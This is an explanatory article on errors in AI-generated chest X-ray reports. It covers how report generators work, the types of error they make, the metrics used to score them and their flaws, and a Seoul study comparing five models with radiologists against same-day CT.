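# Errors in automated chest X-ray reports: missed abnormalities, false findings and sensitivity to image darkness

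## How does a machine write a chest X-ray report, and what counts as a mistake?

Automated chest X-ray reporting uses neural networks to write the report that normally comes from a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images. The network, called a report generator, takes an X-ray and produces free text. Most current report generators are vision-language models, which accept images and text together and produce text. They make errors that matter to patients. A report may leave out an abnormality that is on the image or describe one that isn't, and its findings can change when someone makes the same image darker, lighter or lower in contrast.

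Such systems are in demand because chest X-rays are common and radiologists are scarce. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes chest radiography as the most common imaging study in the world. In 2015, Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people.

For now, machines mostly write drafts, and radiologists check them. The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* found that most reported applications keep AI in an assistive role. In July 2026, the Korean company Deepnoid launched M4CXR, which writes preliminary reports from chest X-rays (배, 2026, *최우식 딥노이드 대표 “판독 보조 넘어 의료 AI 에이전트로 진화”*). The US regulator, the FDA, has given Aidoc's drafting tool First Read its Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval, as Imaging Technology News reported in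 June in *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Aidoc still called the tool investigational on 30 November in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

### What the picture shows

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest to a detector on the far side. Air stops very little of the beam, so healthy lungs look dark. Bone stops much more and looks light, and metal looks lighter still. The heart, blood and other fluids look pale against the lungs, and they look much alike because they stop roughly the same amount of radiation. The image flattens the chest into one plane, so a rib can overlap a tumour. The image's overall darkness depends on exposure and display settings as well as on the patient.

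For a posterior-anterior (PA) view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back. If the patient is too ill to stand, staff bring a portable machine to the bedside, and the beam usually enters from the front (anterior-posterior, AP). In an AP film the heart lies farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow, and the patient often can't take a full breath, which makes the lungs look smaller and whiter. A lateral view, taken from the side, shows areas that the heart and diaphragm hide on these frontal views.

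Research on report generators often uses six terms for abnormalities. Two of them describe problems in the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall. *Pneumothorax* is air in that gap, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. It appears on the film as a fine line with blackness and no lung markings beyond it. A large pneumothorax can be an emergency, and a small one is easy to overlook. *Pleural effusion* is fluid in the same gap. The fluid sinks and whitens the bottom corner of the lung when the patient is standing, but it spreads out behind the lung and may produce only a faint haze when the patient is lying flat.

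*Lung opacity* is a loose term for any patch of lung that is whiter than it should be. *Consolidation* is a denser and more specific kind, in which fluid, pus or blood has replaced the air, often because of pneumonia. *Oedema* is fluid that has leaked from the blood vessels into the lungs, commonly in heart failure, and it blurs the vessels on both sides. *Cardiomegaly* is an enlarged heart, usually judged by whether the heart takes up more than half the inner width of the chest on a PA film. A bedside film magnifies the heart, so a normal heart can look enlarged.

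A full report usually has two parts. The *findings* section describes the film region by region, including normal areas, and the *impression* gives the conclusion in a line or two. Some commercial tools, such as Rad AI's, write the impression from the radiologist's dictation rather than by reading the image. Report length depends heavily on local habit. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), radiologists' reports from a Seoul emergency department had a median length of five words, while reports on the same patients by MedGemma, a Google model, had a median of 275.

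Radiologists also have more information than the image alone. According to Johnson and colleagues, radiologists at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC-CXR data had a short note on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and earlier images to compare with the new one. A report generator often gets only a single frontal image.

### From pixels to sentences

A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The first component of a report generator, the image encoder, turns this grid into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the image. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that is now most common. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, converts each patch into a vector and adds a code for its position. It then passes the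 vectors through a series of layers, each of which updates every patch's vector with information from all the others. A pale area at the base of one lung can therefore affect how the encoder represents the base of the other.

The second component is a language model. In MAIRA-1, a Microsoft system from 2024, an encoder specialised in chest X-rays feeds a general-purpose language model with seven billion parameters, and a small adapter network between them converts the image vectors into a form that the language model can use. The language model then computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, for tokens, which are words or pieces of words), given the image vectors and the words it has already written. The program picks one, often the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the model produces an end marker. Written out, the probability of a whole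 report is a product:

p(report | image) = p(word 1 | image) × p(word 2 | image, word 1) × p(word 3 | image, words 1 and 2) × …

Every factor depends on both the image and the text so far, and the formula doesn't fix how much each contributes. Suppose the model has written "There is no pleural effusion or". The next word will very probably be "pneumothorax", whatever the image shows, because radiologists write that phrase so often. The completed sentence rules out a pneumothorax, even though the model wrote "no" before it reached that word. A model's language prior is the probability it would give to each possible report based on its training text alone, before the image has any influence.

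Some systems copy sentences from existing reports instead of composing new ones. CXR-RePaiR, from 2021, compares the image with a store of such sentences and returns the closest matches. Radiologists wrote all of these sentences, but the system can easily return one that is wrong for the image.

The model is trained on pairs of images and radiologists' reports. At each position in a report, the training program takes the probability that the model gave to the radiologist's actual next word and computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is about 0.1 for a word with probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for a word with probability 0.01. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total penalty. This procedure rewards being right about the patient only so far as that helps to predict the radiologist's words, and in its plain form it gives "no"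 in "no pneumothorax" the same weight as any other word. Some developers try to correct for this. Tran and colleagues describe a 2021 model, M2 Transformer, whose developers followed ordinary training with a second stage that rewarded factual completeness and consistency.

Most of the training text comes from MIMIC-CXR, which holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations of 65,379 patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson and colleagues identified everyone who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016 and collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years. About 66% of the images come from examinations with PA and lateral views and 33% from portable bedside ones. Most of the 14 systems that Tran and colleagues reviewed were trained on MIMIC-CXR. Many other large collections offer only labels such as "effusion: yes". *CXR-LLaVA*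 draws on 592,580 frontal X-rays from several countries, but its free-text reports come only from MIMIC.

A model that learns to write reports from MIMIC-CXR learns the habits of one hospital's radiologists and that hospital's mix of patients. *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports that, of 248,263 frontal images in that dataset, 33.3% are labelled "no finding", 22.4% airspace opacity and 19.7% cardiomegaly. The model also learns phrases that only make sense alongside an earlier film, because the Boston radiologists had that film when they wrote their reports.

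### The kinds of error

Take an invented case. A single frontal X-ray shows a small pneumothorax on the right and a moderate pleural effusion on the left. The heart is of normal size. The system receives this one image and no earlier ones, and it produces the following:

> Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax. No significant change from the previous study.

| Generated text | The actual situation | Kind of error |
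|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax. | Small right pneumothorax | Missed finding |
| Mild cardiomegaly. | Heart of normal size | False finding |
| Small right pleural effusion. | Moderate left pleural effusion | Wrong attribute (side and size) |
| No significant change from the previous study. | The system received no previous study | Unsupported statement |

A *missed finding* is an abnormality that the report either denies or never mentions. A *false finding* is one that the report describes but the patient doesn't have. Lim and colleagues show an example of each. Lingshu, a model from Alibaba, failed to report a large right pneumothorax in a 26-year-old man with chest pain. MedVersa, a model from Harvard, reported a pneumothorax in a 35-year-old man who didn't have one.

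*Wrong attributes* are harder to count. The invented report puts the effusion on the wrong side, which could be scored as one error of side or as two errors, a missed effusion on the left and a false one on the right. Certainty is an attribute too. Radiologists hedge on purpose, and "possible pneumonia" means something different to the treating doctor than "pneumonia". In *HalluCXR*, a test of six models, Wang and Li (2026) did not penalise a model for mentioning a finding that the radiologist had left uncertain.

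An *unsupported statement* is one that the given image could not justify even if it were true. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) quotes several from a version of MedGemma that had no access to earlier images, including "Interval increase in bilateral pleural effusions" and "Stable cardiomegaly". The patient may well have had a large heart for years, but the model's input did not show this. Comparisons are the typical case, but MedVersa also added a statement about communication with a physician to its report on the 26-year-old.

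Researchers classify these mistakes differently. *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for planting realistic errors in reports, cites an earlier scheme by Yu and colleagues with six categories: a false finding, an omitted finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison that the radiologist's report lacks, and the omission of a comparison that it has. *ReXErr* itself lists 12 types, including errors about tubes and pacemakers and purely linguistic ones such as typing errors and contradictions. It also labels every sentence that refers to an earlier scan neutral, because an algorithm can't check it without more context. The last sentence of the invented report would therefore be neutral in *ReXErr*, but an error under the scheme of Yu and colleagues if the radiologist's report made no comparison.

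### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Much of the literature calls some or all of these errors hallucinations. The word has two main senses. It can mean a false finding, sometimes along with other errors, or it can mean only an unsupported statement.

Wang and Li define hallucination broadly. Their eight types include omissions, findings placed on the wrong side and overstated severity, as well as invented findings. By their count, 61.9% to 82.3% of outputs contained at least one hallucination, depending on the model. Lim and colleagues use the term only for information that nobody could derive from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a patient's history or a mention of the lateral view. In their study, the rate ranged from 0.3% of reports for AIRead, a commercial Korean model, to 17.4% for Microsoft's MAIRA-2.

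The studies define hallucination differently, so their rates don't show that the models in the Seoul study were many times more reliable. Lim and colleagues count the false pneumothorax that MedVersa reported as a false positive, not a hallucination. Wang and Li would count both it and the large pneumothorax that Lingshu missed as hallucinations. Under the Seoul definition, the invented report contains one hallucination, the comparison with a previous study. The keyword check behind the 61.9–82.3% figures looks only for false and missed findings, so it would flag the cardiomegaly and the pneumothorax but miss the error in the effusion, which is named correctly but placed on the wrong side. The studies also differ in other ways (Wang and Li pooled free descriptions with yes-or-no questions and requests for a diagnosis), but the definitions alone would make the rates incomparable.

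Other definitions of hallucination fall somewhere in between. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) counted fabricated findings and mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body, but not omissions. Seven models from late 2024 and early 2025, most of them general-purpose, hallucinated in 73.9% of their answers about X-rays. *CogRad* (2026), which describes a report generator made of several cooperating agents, gives a "hallucination rate" of 0.437 for false findings and a separate "miss rate" of 0.439 on one public test set. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* calls the existing definitions inconsistent and in some cases contradictory.

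A model can have a low rate of hallucination in the narrow sense and still often miss important findings. In a study by Lim and colleagues, three radiologists found hallucinations in 11.0% of Lingshu's reports and 17.4% of MAIRA-2's. However, they judged that 43.0% of Lingshu's reports contained an unacceptable, clinically significant miss, compared with 24.5% of MAIRA-2's.

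## How are the errors counted, and can the counts be trusted?

Most studies score a generated report by comparing it with a reference report that a radiologist wrote about the same image. A test set can hold thousands of these pairs, too many for radiologists to reread every time a developer changes a model, so a program called a metric makes the comparison. Some metrics count shared words, others compare lists of diagnoses, and the newest use a large language model to find the errors.

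Several metrics build on the same three quantities. Take the findings that both reports contain (true positives, TP), those that only the generated report contains (false positives, FP) and those that only the reference contains (false negatives, FN). Then:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

False findings lower precision and missed findings lower recall, so F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Recall is the same as sensitivity if the reference is right.

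### Comparing words, labels and entities

Suppose the reference report reads "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." and the generated report reads "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." The missing "No" creates a false finding that could send a doctor urgently to the patient.

BLEU, which comes from research on machine translation, measures overlap between strings of words. Its two-word version, BLEU-2, takes the share of the generated report's single words that also occur in the reference (p₁) and the share of its two-word sequences that do (p₂):

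BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

The factor b drops below 1 when the generated report is shorter than the reference. Here all five generated words occur in the reference, so p₁ is 1. Of the four two-word sequences, only "effusion pneumothorax" is not in the reference, so p₂ is 0.75. The missing word makes b 0.82, so the score is 0.71. A correct rewording of the reference, "Small effusion on the left. No pneumothorax.", gets 0.35, about half the score of the report with the false emergency.

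CheXbert, a language model, instead converts each report into 14 diagnostic labels, such as "pleural effusion: present", and the F1 score measures how well the two sets of labels match. In the example, the effusion matches and the pneumothorax is a false positive, so precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. Many studies use only five of the labels, which Tran and colleagues list as atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. Pneumothorax isn't among them, so the dangerous report gets a perfect F1 of 1 on these five labels. Lee, Cho and colleagues, in *SPEC-CXR*, found that even the full set of 14 labels fully covered the abnormal findings and diagnoses in only 56.8% of the MIMIC-CXR test reports.

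RadGraph F1 is finer-grained. A specialised model turns each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical entities ("effusion", "left") and whose edges are relations between them ("effusion is located at pleural"). Each node's type records whether an observation is present, absent or uncertain. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the metric as the average of two F1 scores, one for matching nodes and one for matching edges. If the extraction is correct, the pneumothorax in the example fails to match because its type has changed from absent to present. The other four entities match, as do all three relations, none of which involves the pneumothorax, so the score is 0.90. The harmless rewording scores lower, at about 0.64, because it lacks the word "pleural" and the relations that involve it.

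*Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* reports that published RadGraph F1 values for report generators range from about 0.15 to 0.49, and notes that the extraction model also makes mistakes. A faithful report worded differently from the reference therefore can't be expected to score 1, although an exact copy would.

RadCliQ combines several of these. It feeds BLEU, RadGraph F1, a CheXbert similarity score and BERTScore (which compares numerical representations of the two texts) into a formula fitted to radiologists' error counts. A lower score is better. RadCliQ grew out of a 2023 study in which a Harvard team compared existing metrics with six radiologists' error counts on 200 pairs of reports. The metrics misinterpreted some clinical errors and overlooked others, according to Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* The radiologists' counts became a public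 benchmark, ReXVal, on which developers now test most new metrics.

### Language models as judges

Newer metrics give both reports to a large language model with instructions to list the differences. GREEN uses the six error categories of Yu and colleagues, from false findings to omitted comparisons, and separates errors that matter clinically from those that don't. Its score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

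In the example, the effusion matches and the pneumothorax is a significant error, so the score is 1/2.

GREEN counts every significant error equally, whether it involves a life-threatening pneumothorax or a modest effusion. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives errors different weights. It has three main classes of error: false findings, missing findings, and attribute errors in findings that both reports contain. Attribute errors are of eight kinds: location, severity, shape or appearance, measurement, certainty, underinterpretation, overinterpretation, and comparison with earlier images. The judge model, by default OpenAI's GPT-5.2, gives each abnormal finding one of four weights, following rules that heart and lung radiologists helped to write.

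| Class of finding | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | Tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable but not urgent | 0.5 | Nodule, moderate effusion, consolidation |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | Extra rib in the neck, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | Worn spine, age-related aortic changes |

The weight CRIMSON gives an error depends partly on the patient's age and the reason for the examination. Calcium in the aorta gets no weight in a 75-year-old but can be actionable in a 25-year-old. CRIMSON ignores statements that something is normal, because radiologists vary widely in how many they write.

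The score then starts from

S = (C − F) / W

where W is the total weight of the abnormal findings in the reference, F is the total weight of the false findings, and C is the credit for matched findings. A matched finding of weight w earns w × w/(w + a), where a adds up 0.5 for each attribute error that could change treatment. If S is negative, the metric replaces it with −(F − C)/(1 + F − C), which never falls below −1. A perfect report scores 1. A report that simply declares the chest normal scores 0, unless the chest really is normal. In the example, if the effusion weighs 0.5 and the pneumothorax 1, S is (0.5 − 1)/0.5 = −1, and the final score is −0.33.

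Under these formulas, false findings can push the score below 0, but missed findings cannot. A report that calls the chest normal when the patient has a tension pneumothorax scores 0, while one that adds a nonexistent nodule in a healthy patient scores −0.33. Baharoon and colleagues designed the scale around the work of a radiologist who edits a normal template, and this ranking makes sense for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an error is. A report that puts a pneumothorax on the wrong side also keeps two-thirds of the credit for that finding.

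*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) presents a more transparent metric. It splits both reports into single findings, including normal ones, pairs those about the same thing, and grades each difference as critical, urgent, notable or routine. The main result is the number of critical, urgent and notable errors per report. A radiologist can check each error because it is linked to a particular pair of findings.

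The table gives the scores of the two generated reports, assuming that each labeller or judge does its job correctly.

| Metric | "Small left pleural effusion. Pneumothorax." | "Small effusion on the left. No pneumothorax." |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| CheXbert F1, 14 labels | 0.67 | 1 |
| CheXbert F1, 5 labels | 1 | 1 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| GREEN | 0.50 | 1 |
| CRIMSON | −0.33 | 1 |
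| RadMatch (errors, lower is better) | 1 | 0 |

### Do the judges agree with radiologists?

Researchers usually test a metric with Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently the metric and radiologists put pairs of reports in the same order. A τ of 1 means they always agree on the order, and 0 means no relation. On four sets of 50 reports from ReXVal, Baharoon and colleagues found a τ of 0.13 to 0.52 for BLEU, 0.18 to 0.46 for CheXbert, 0.41 to 0.64 for RadGraph and 0.62 to 0.70 for GREEN. The τ for CRIMSON's score was 0.61 to 0.71, hardly better than GREEN's, but a plain sum of its weighted errors reached 0.77 to 0.80. RadCliQ had a τ of only 0.12 to 0.35, although Lee and colleagues report 0.615 for it on all 200 reports together. A metric's agreement with radiologists evidently depends considerably on which reports they rank and which errors they count.

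How well a metric performs also depends on who built the benchmark. Baharoon and colleagues wrote 30 test cases to probe the weaknesses of earlier metrics. CRIMSON passed all 30, and GREEN, the next best, passed 10. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) tested both metrics on a different collection of chest X-ray reports, using other language models as judges. CRIMSON's τ was 0.20 to 0.26 and GREEN's was 0.29 to 0.33. Adding up the errors GREEN found gave a higher τ than either, at 0.51 to 0.56.

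RadMatch's τ on ReXVal is 0.79, close to the 0.81 between radiologists. However, Corbière and colleagues found that asking the same language model to count the errors in a single step worked about as well. RadMatch's advantage is that it leaves a record of the errors. Three radiologists checked that record for 60 examinations, most of them CT, and confirmed 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often with the grading, judging only 75 of the 100 errors that RadMatch had called significant to be so.

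Language-model judges also tend to undercount omissions. Bologna and colleagues took radiologists' reports, planted one to three errors of a single kind in each, and asked the judges to count them. The judges found most of the false findings but undercounted when a report lacked two or three findings. For one judge model, τ between planted and detected errors was 0.87 to 0.91 for false findings and 0.74 to 0.75 for omissions. Most of these reports concerned other kinds of scan, and on chest X-ray reports with errors marked by radiologists, the judges did about equally well on both kinds of error. Even so, a generator that leaves out several findings may get a better score than it deserves. Most judges also overestimated the total number of errors in reports with fewer than six and underestimated it in reports with more.

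### A template that ignores the image

Corbière and colleagues also wrote a fixed report describing a normal chest and used it for every patient, whatever the X-ray showed. They scored it against ten models on 590 examinations from IU-Xray, a public collection from Indiana University.

The template averaged 0.38 significant errors per report. The best model, MAIRA-2, averaged 0.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The smaller version of Lingshu also did about as well as the template. The other eight models did significantly worse, with the largest MedGemma averaging the most errors, at 0.94 per report.

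Most of the patients in IU-Xray are healthy. Its reports contain an average of only 0.65 significant findings, and half of those are negative statements that answer the doctor's question. A template that always declares the chest normal is therefore right most of the time, even though it would miss every pneumothorax and every tumour. This makes an error count of 0.37 on this test set very weak evidence that a model can detect disease. Some of the models clearly could detect it. CheXOne, a model specialised in chest X-rays, conveyed 60% of the significant findings in the references, against 43% for the template, but it lost that advantage by adding an average of 0.18 unsupported or misstated findings per report.

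The share of a model's positive reports that are correct depends on how common the finding is. A model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would be correct in 84% of its positive reports if 40% of patients had the finding, as might happen in an intensive care unit. If 2% had it, as might happen in a screening clinic, only 14% of its positive reports would be correct.

On MIMIC-CXR, where reports average 2.9 significant findings, the template left 2.53 errors per report. Three models left fewer, with 2.08 for CheXagent-2, 2.27 for CheXOne and 2.28 for MAIRA-2. The gain is real, but smaller than it would seem to a reader who assumed that a useless report leaves at least 2.9 errors. Averages over all findings also hide poor results on particular findings. Lee and colleagues sorted findings and diagnoses into 15 groups, and even the best of three leading models had an F1 below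 0.2 in nine of them.

### The reference can be wrong

All these metrics use the radiologist's report as the standard of truth. Much of the evidence supporting them does too, because the radiologists in these benchmarks judged each generated report against the reference. If the original radiologist missed a nodule and the model reported it, the nodule counts as a false finding, so no model can score better than the radiologists who wrote the reference reports.

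Radiologists sometimes leave findings out of their reports. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists reread images from CheXpert, a large collection from Stanford, and looked for three findings. When at least one of them saw an enlarged heart, the original report did not mention it in up to 43.8% of cases. Some of these omissions may not be mistakes, because one "probably" from one reader was enough to count, and a radiologist may not bother to repeat that a patient's heart is large. But a model that mentioned the enlarged heart would still lose points when scored against the original report. Original reports also contain false statements. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found at least one wrong sentence in 11.0% of them, almost as often as in the generated reports.

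Reference reports also contain comparisons with earlier films, which a model that received only the current image can't match except by guessing. Lim and colleagues excluded the 19 patients whose radiologists had made such comparisons, whereas RadMatch counts a missing comparison as an error if the comparison described a change. Comparisons are also especially hard for language-model judges to score. In a manual check of 50 pairs of reports, Lee and colleagues agreed with their judge on 91.8% of decisions about whether a finding was present but only 75.3% of those about change over time.

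Scores can also depend on local reporting style. For *ReXamine-Global* (2024), Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues collected 240 chest X-ray reports from hospitals in six countries. Those from Taiwan were full of abbreviations, and those from the United States were long and divided into sections. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and add a few errors, to stand in for the output of a flawed model. They then scored this text against both the original report and the rewritten but error-free version, so the errors were the same both times. Six of the seven metrics, including BLEU-2, RadGraph F1 and RadCliQ, gave significantly better scores when the styles matched, in all six countries. The seventh, a GPT-4 judge that counted faulty lines, was unaffected.

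Differences in the style of the reference reports can even change which model ranks first. Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Practice Matters*, used a language model to rewrite the references of four test sets in 12 ways, for instance by shortening the normal findings or merging parts of the anatomy. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports against the originals and found a difference that could change treatment in 1.2%. The researchers then scored the same reports from nine models against the original and rewritten references. On MIMIC-CXR, with RadCliQ as the metric, Libra came first and CheXOne third against the original references. When the normal findings were shortened to a summary, CheXOne came first and Libra second. Across all 12 rewritings, CheXOne was significantly ahead of Libra in six, Libra was ahead in two, and the other four were ties.

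Vocabulary explains part of this. MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and the middle of the chest together, in 59.6% of its reports on one test set, while a small MedGemma model uses it in 0.7%. When the rewritten references also merged the two regions, MedVersa's score rose and MedGemma's fell. Scores for individual reports can change much more. GREEN gave 0.833 to one generated report that missed an old scar in the lung but described the normal areas correctly. The same report got 0 against a reference that described the same normal findings in more general terms. CRIMSON was the steadiest of the main metrics, largely because it ignores normal findings. RadCliQ, the default on the public leaderboard ReXrank, was among the least steady. A lead of a few hundredths on such a leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one model reads X-rays better than another.

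The metric in *RadRef* (2026) scores a report without a reference report. Two radiologists marked the errors in 100 generated reports and in the human reports on the same images. The metric ranked the human and generated reports in the same order as the radiologists on 63.0% of examinations. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the metric can't replace the radiologists yet.

### Blinded readers and CT

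An alternative is to have radiologists judge the reports without knowing who or what wrote them. For 478 emergency patients in Seoul, Lim and colleagues mixed the reports of five models with the original radiologists' reports in random order, and three chest radiologists rated every one. One model's reports were rated higher than the original reports. The blinding can't have been complete, because MedGemma's reports were so much longer than the original ones that a reader could often guess the source.

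The readers used RADPEER, a scale that the American College of Radiology (ACR) created for radiologists to review one another's work. The ACR's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines the scores as follows.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the interpretation |
| 2a, 2b | The reviewer disagrees, but the miss is understandable |
| 3a, 3b | The reviewer disagrees, and a radiologist should get this right most of the time |

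The letter b marks a discrepancy that is likely to be clinically significant, and a marks one that is unlikely to be. The "unacceptable, clinically significant" misses in the Seoul study are the reports scored 3b. Lim and colleagues also gave a stricter figure that includes the 2b reports. RADPEER gives the whole report one score, so it doesn't separate missed findings from false ones or show how many errors there were. The readers therefore also rated how much editing each report would need, from unusable to acceptable as it stands.

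Readers disagree about how many errors a report contains, and disagree more about how many are significant. When pairs of radiologists marked errors in 300 CT reports for Corbière and colleagues, τ between their counts was 0.69 for all errors and 0.40 for significant ones. A study with one or two readers can therefore produce a rate of significant errors that other readers wouldn't reproduce.

CT scans can settle some of these disputes because they image the chest in thin slices, so the ribs and heart don't hide what lies behind them. All of the Seoul patients had a CT scan on the same day as their X-ray. One of three radiologists checked each scan for 15 kinds of abnormality, and the researchers calculated every model's sensitivity and specificity against these readings. When models are scored against CT instead of a reference report, they can get credit for finding something that the first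 radiologist overlooked, and the radiologists' own misses also show up.

But CT shows things that no X-ray can. Lim and colleagues say X-rays are inherently limited for detecting emphysema (damaged, overinflated lung), miliary nodules (a scatter of tiny spots) and free air in the abdomen, and warn that sensitivities measured against CT may therefore be too low. None of the five models reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, but not all ten misses can fairly be attributed to the software. Mistakes by the labelling program that converts each free-text report into a list of findings also affect these calculations. Patients who get a CT scan on the day of their X-ray are also sicker than most. In Seoul, 42.3% had a pleural effusion and 53.8% a lung opacity, so a model's precision in that group would not apply to a clinic where most chests are normal.

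## How often are generated reports wrong?

Error rates for generated chest X-ray reports vary widely. When three radiologists judged five models on the same patients, they found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss in 5.3% of one model's reports and 43.0% of another's. Rates from other studies vary about as much, because the studies also differ in their patients and in how they define an error.

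### Five models in a Seoul emergency department

Lim and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using 478 patients who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. The patients' median age was 67, and half had an anteroposterior (AP) film. The original radiologists had read 156 of the X-rays as normal, but only 78 of the same-day CT scans were normal.

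Anyone can download four of the five models: Lingshu, MAIRA-2, MedGemma and MedVersa. The fifth, AIRead, is a research product of the Korean company Soombit.ai, which trained it on about 14 million X-rays with reports from hospitals in Korea and the United States. Lim and colleagues gave every model one frontal image and nothing else. MAIRA-2 can also use a lateral view, earlier images and the reason for the examination, so it had less information than its developers intended. The study used the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma because Google had not yet released the larger version that accepts images.

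The three blinded readers, who also co-wrote the study, saw the X-ray but not the CT. Each of the six sources received 1,434 ratings, and the table shows results as shares of those ratings. The study uses "hallucination" narrowly, to mean only unsupported statements.

| Share of ratings | Original radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma | MAIRA-2 | MedVersa | Lingshu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, clinically significant miss (RADPEER 3b) | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% | 24.5% | 25.9% | 43.0% |
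| Any clinically significant miss (2b or 3b) | 30.3% | 20.3% | 27.9% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 57.1% |
| Acceptable as it stands or after minor edits | 74.3% | 84.5% | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.7% | 41.1% |
| Acceptable as it stands | 43.5% | 58.2% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 39.7% | 25.3% |
| Hallucination | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.4% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Clear language | 78.1% | 82.9% | 69.7% | 78.4% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

AIRead's reports had fewer serious misses than the radiologists' reports, MedGemma's had slightly more, and those from the other three models had many more. MedVersa and Lingshu had the clearest language but also the highest rates of serious misses, so clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy. Most sources did much worse on older patients. The 3b rate was 9.3% for patients under 65 and 17.7% for older patients in the radiologists' reports, and 17.0% and 30.7% in MAIRA-2's. AIRead's rate rose only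 from 4.8% to 5.7%.

On 31% of the reports, the readers were split over whether there was a 3b miss. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.39 overall and 0.07 for AIRead's reports alone. The readers agreed that AIRead's serious misses were rare but hardly ever agreed on which reports contained them. The published agreement figures imply that at most nine of AIRead's 478 reports got a 3b from two or more readers, compared with at least 22 of the original reports. AIRead therefore still had fewer 3b misses when a majority of readers had to agree. However, the 5.3% figure is an average of individual ratings, not a count of errors that all the readers identified.

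The results also call for caution because the data come from one hospital and one author works for Soombit.ai. A nationwide strike by junior doctors also began during the study. From March 2024, board-certified radiologists had to report the emergency films on top of their usual work, and Lim and colleagues think this may have lowered their performance. But the strike can't explain the whole gap. Residents (doctors still training as specialists) had reported most of the films before it, and 13.3% of the ratings of those reports were 3b, against 5.6% for AIRead on the same patients. Some radiologists may also have finished their reports after seeing the CT, which would have made them look better than they were.

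RADPEER may also favour systems that mention everything. MedGemma gave long lists of possible abnormalities, which lowered its clarity score but did little to lower its RADPEER score. The original reports had a median length of five words, which left far more room for omissions.

### Finding by finding, against CT

The study gives each source's sensitivity and specificity for the 15 abnormalities on the CT checklist. The table shows five of these abnormalities, with sensitivity before specificity. For pneumothorax, which only nine patients had, it gives the number of cases found.

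| Source | Pneumothorax (9 patients) | Pleural effusion (202) | Lung opacity (257) | Nodule or mass (112) | Cardiomegaly (75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original radiologists | 7 | 43.1% / 97.5% | 60.7% / 85.1% | 20.5% / 97.0% | 21.3% / 98.3% |
| AIRead | 7 | 68.3% / 92.0% | 77.8% / 70.6% | 36.6% / 87.4% | 86.7% / 77.9% |
| MedGemma | 2 | 71.8% / 75.0% | 76.7% / 47.5% | 26.8% / 82.8% | 73.3% / 81.1% |
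| MAIRA-2 | 5 | 43.6% / 91.3% | 51.4% / 82.8% | 7.1% / 98.1% | 72.0% / 85.6% |
| MedVersa | 4 | 48.0% / 97.1% | 39.3% / 86.9% | 3.6% / 98.4% | 69.3% / 87.3% |
| Lingshu | 0 | 21.3% / 90.2% | 16.3% / 89.1% | 0.9% / 99.5% | 86.7% / 61.5% |

Nine cases of pneumothorax are too few to rank the sources precisely. The 95% confidence interval is 40% to 97% for a source that found seven of the nine, and 0% to 34% for one that found none. The data are therefore enough to distinguish AIRead from Lingshu but not MAIRA-2 from MedVersa. Most sources rarely reported pneumothorax falsely, but MedGemma did so nine times, so only two of its 11 positive reports were right.

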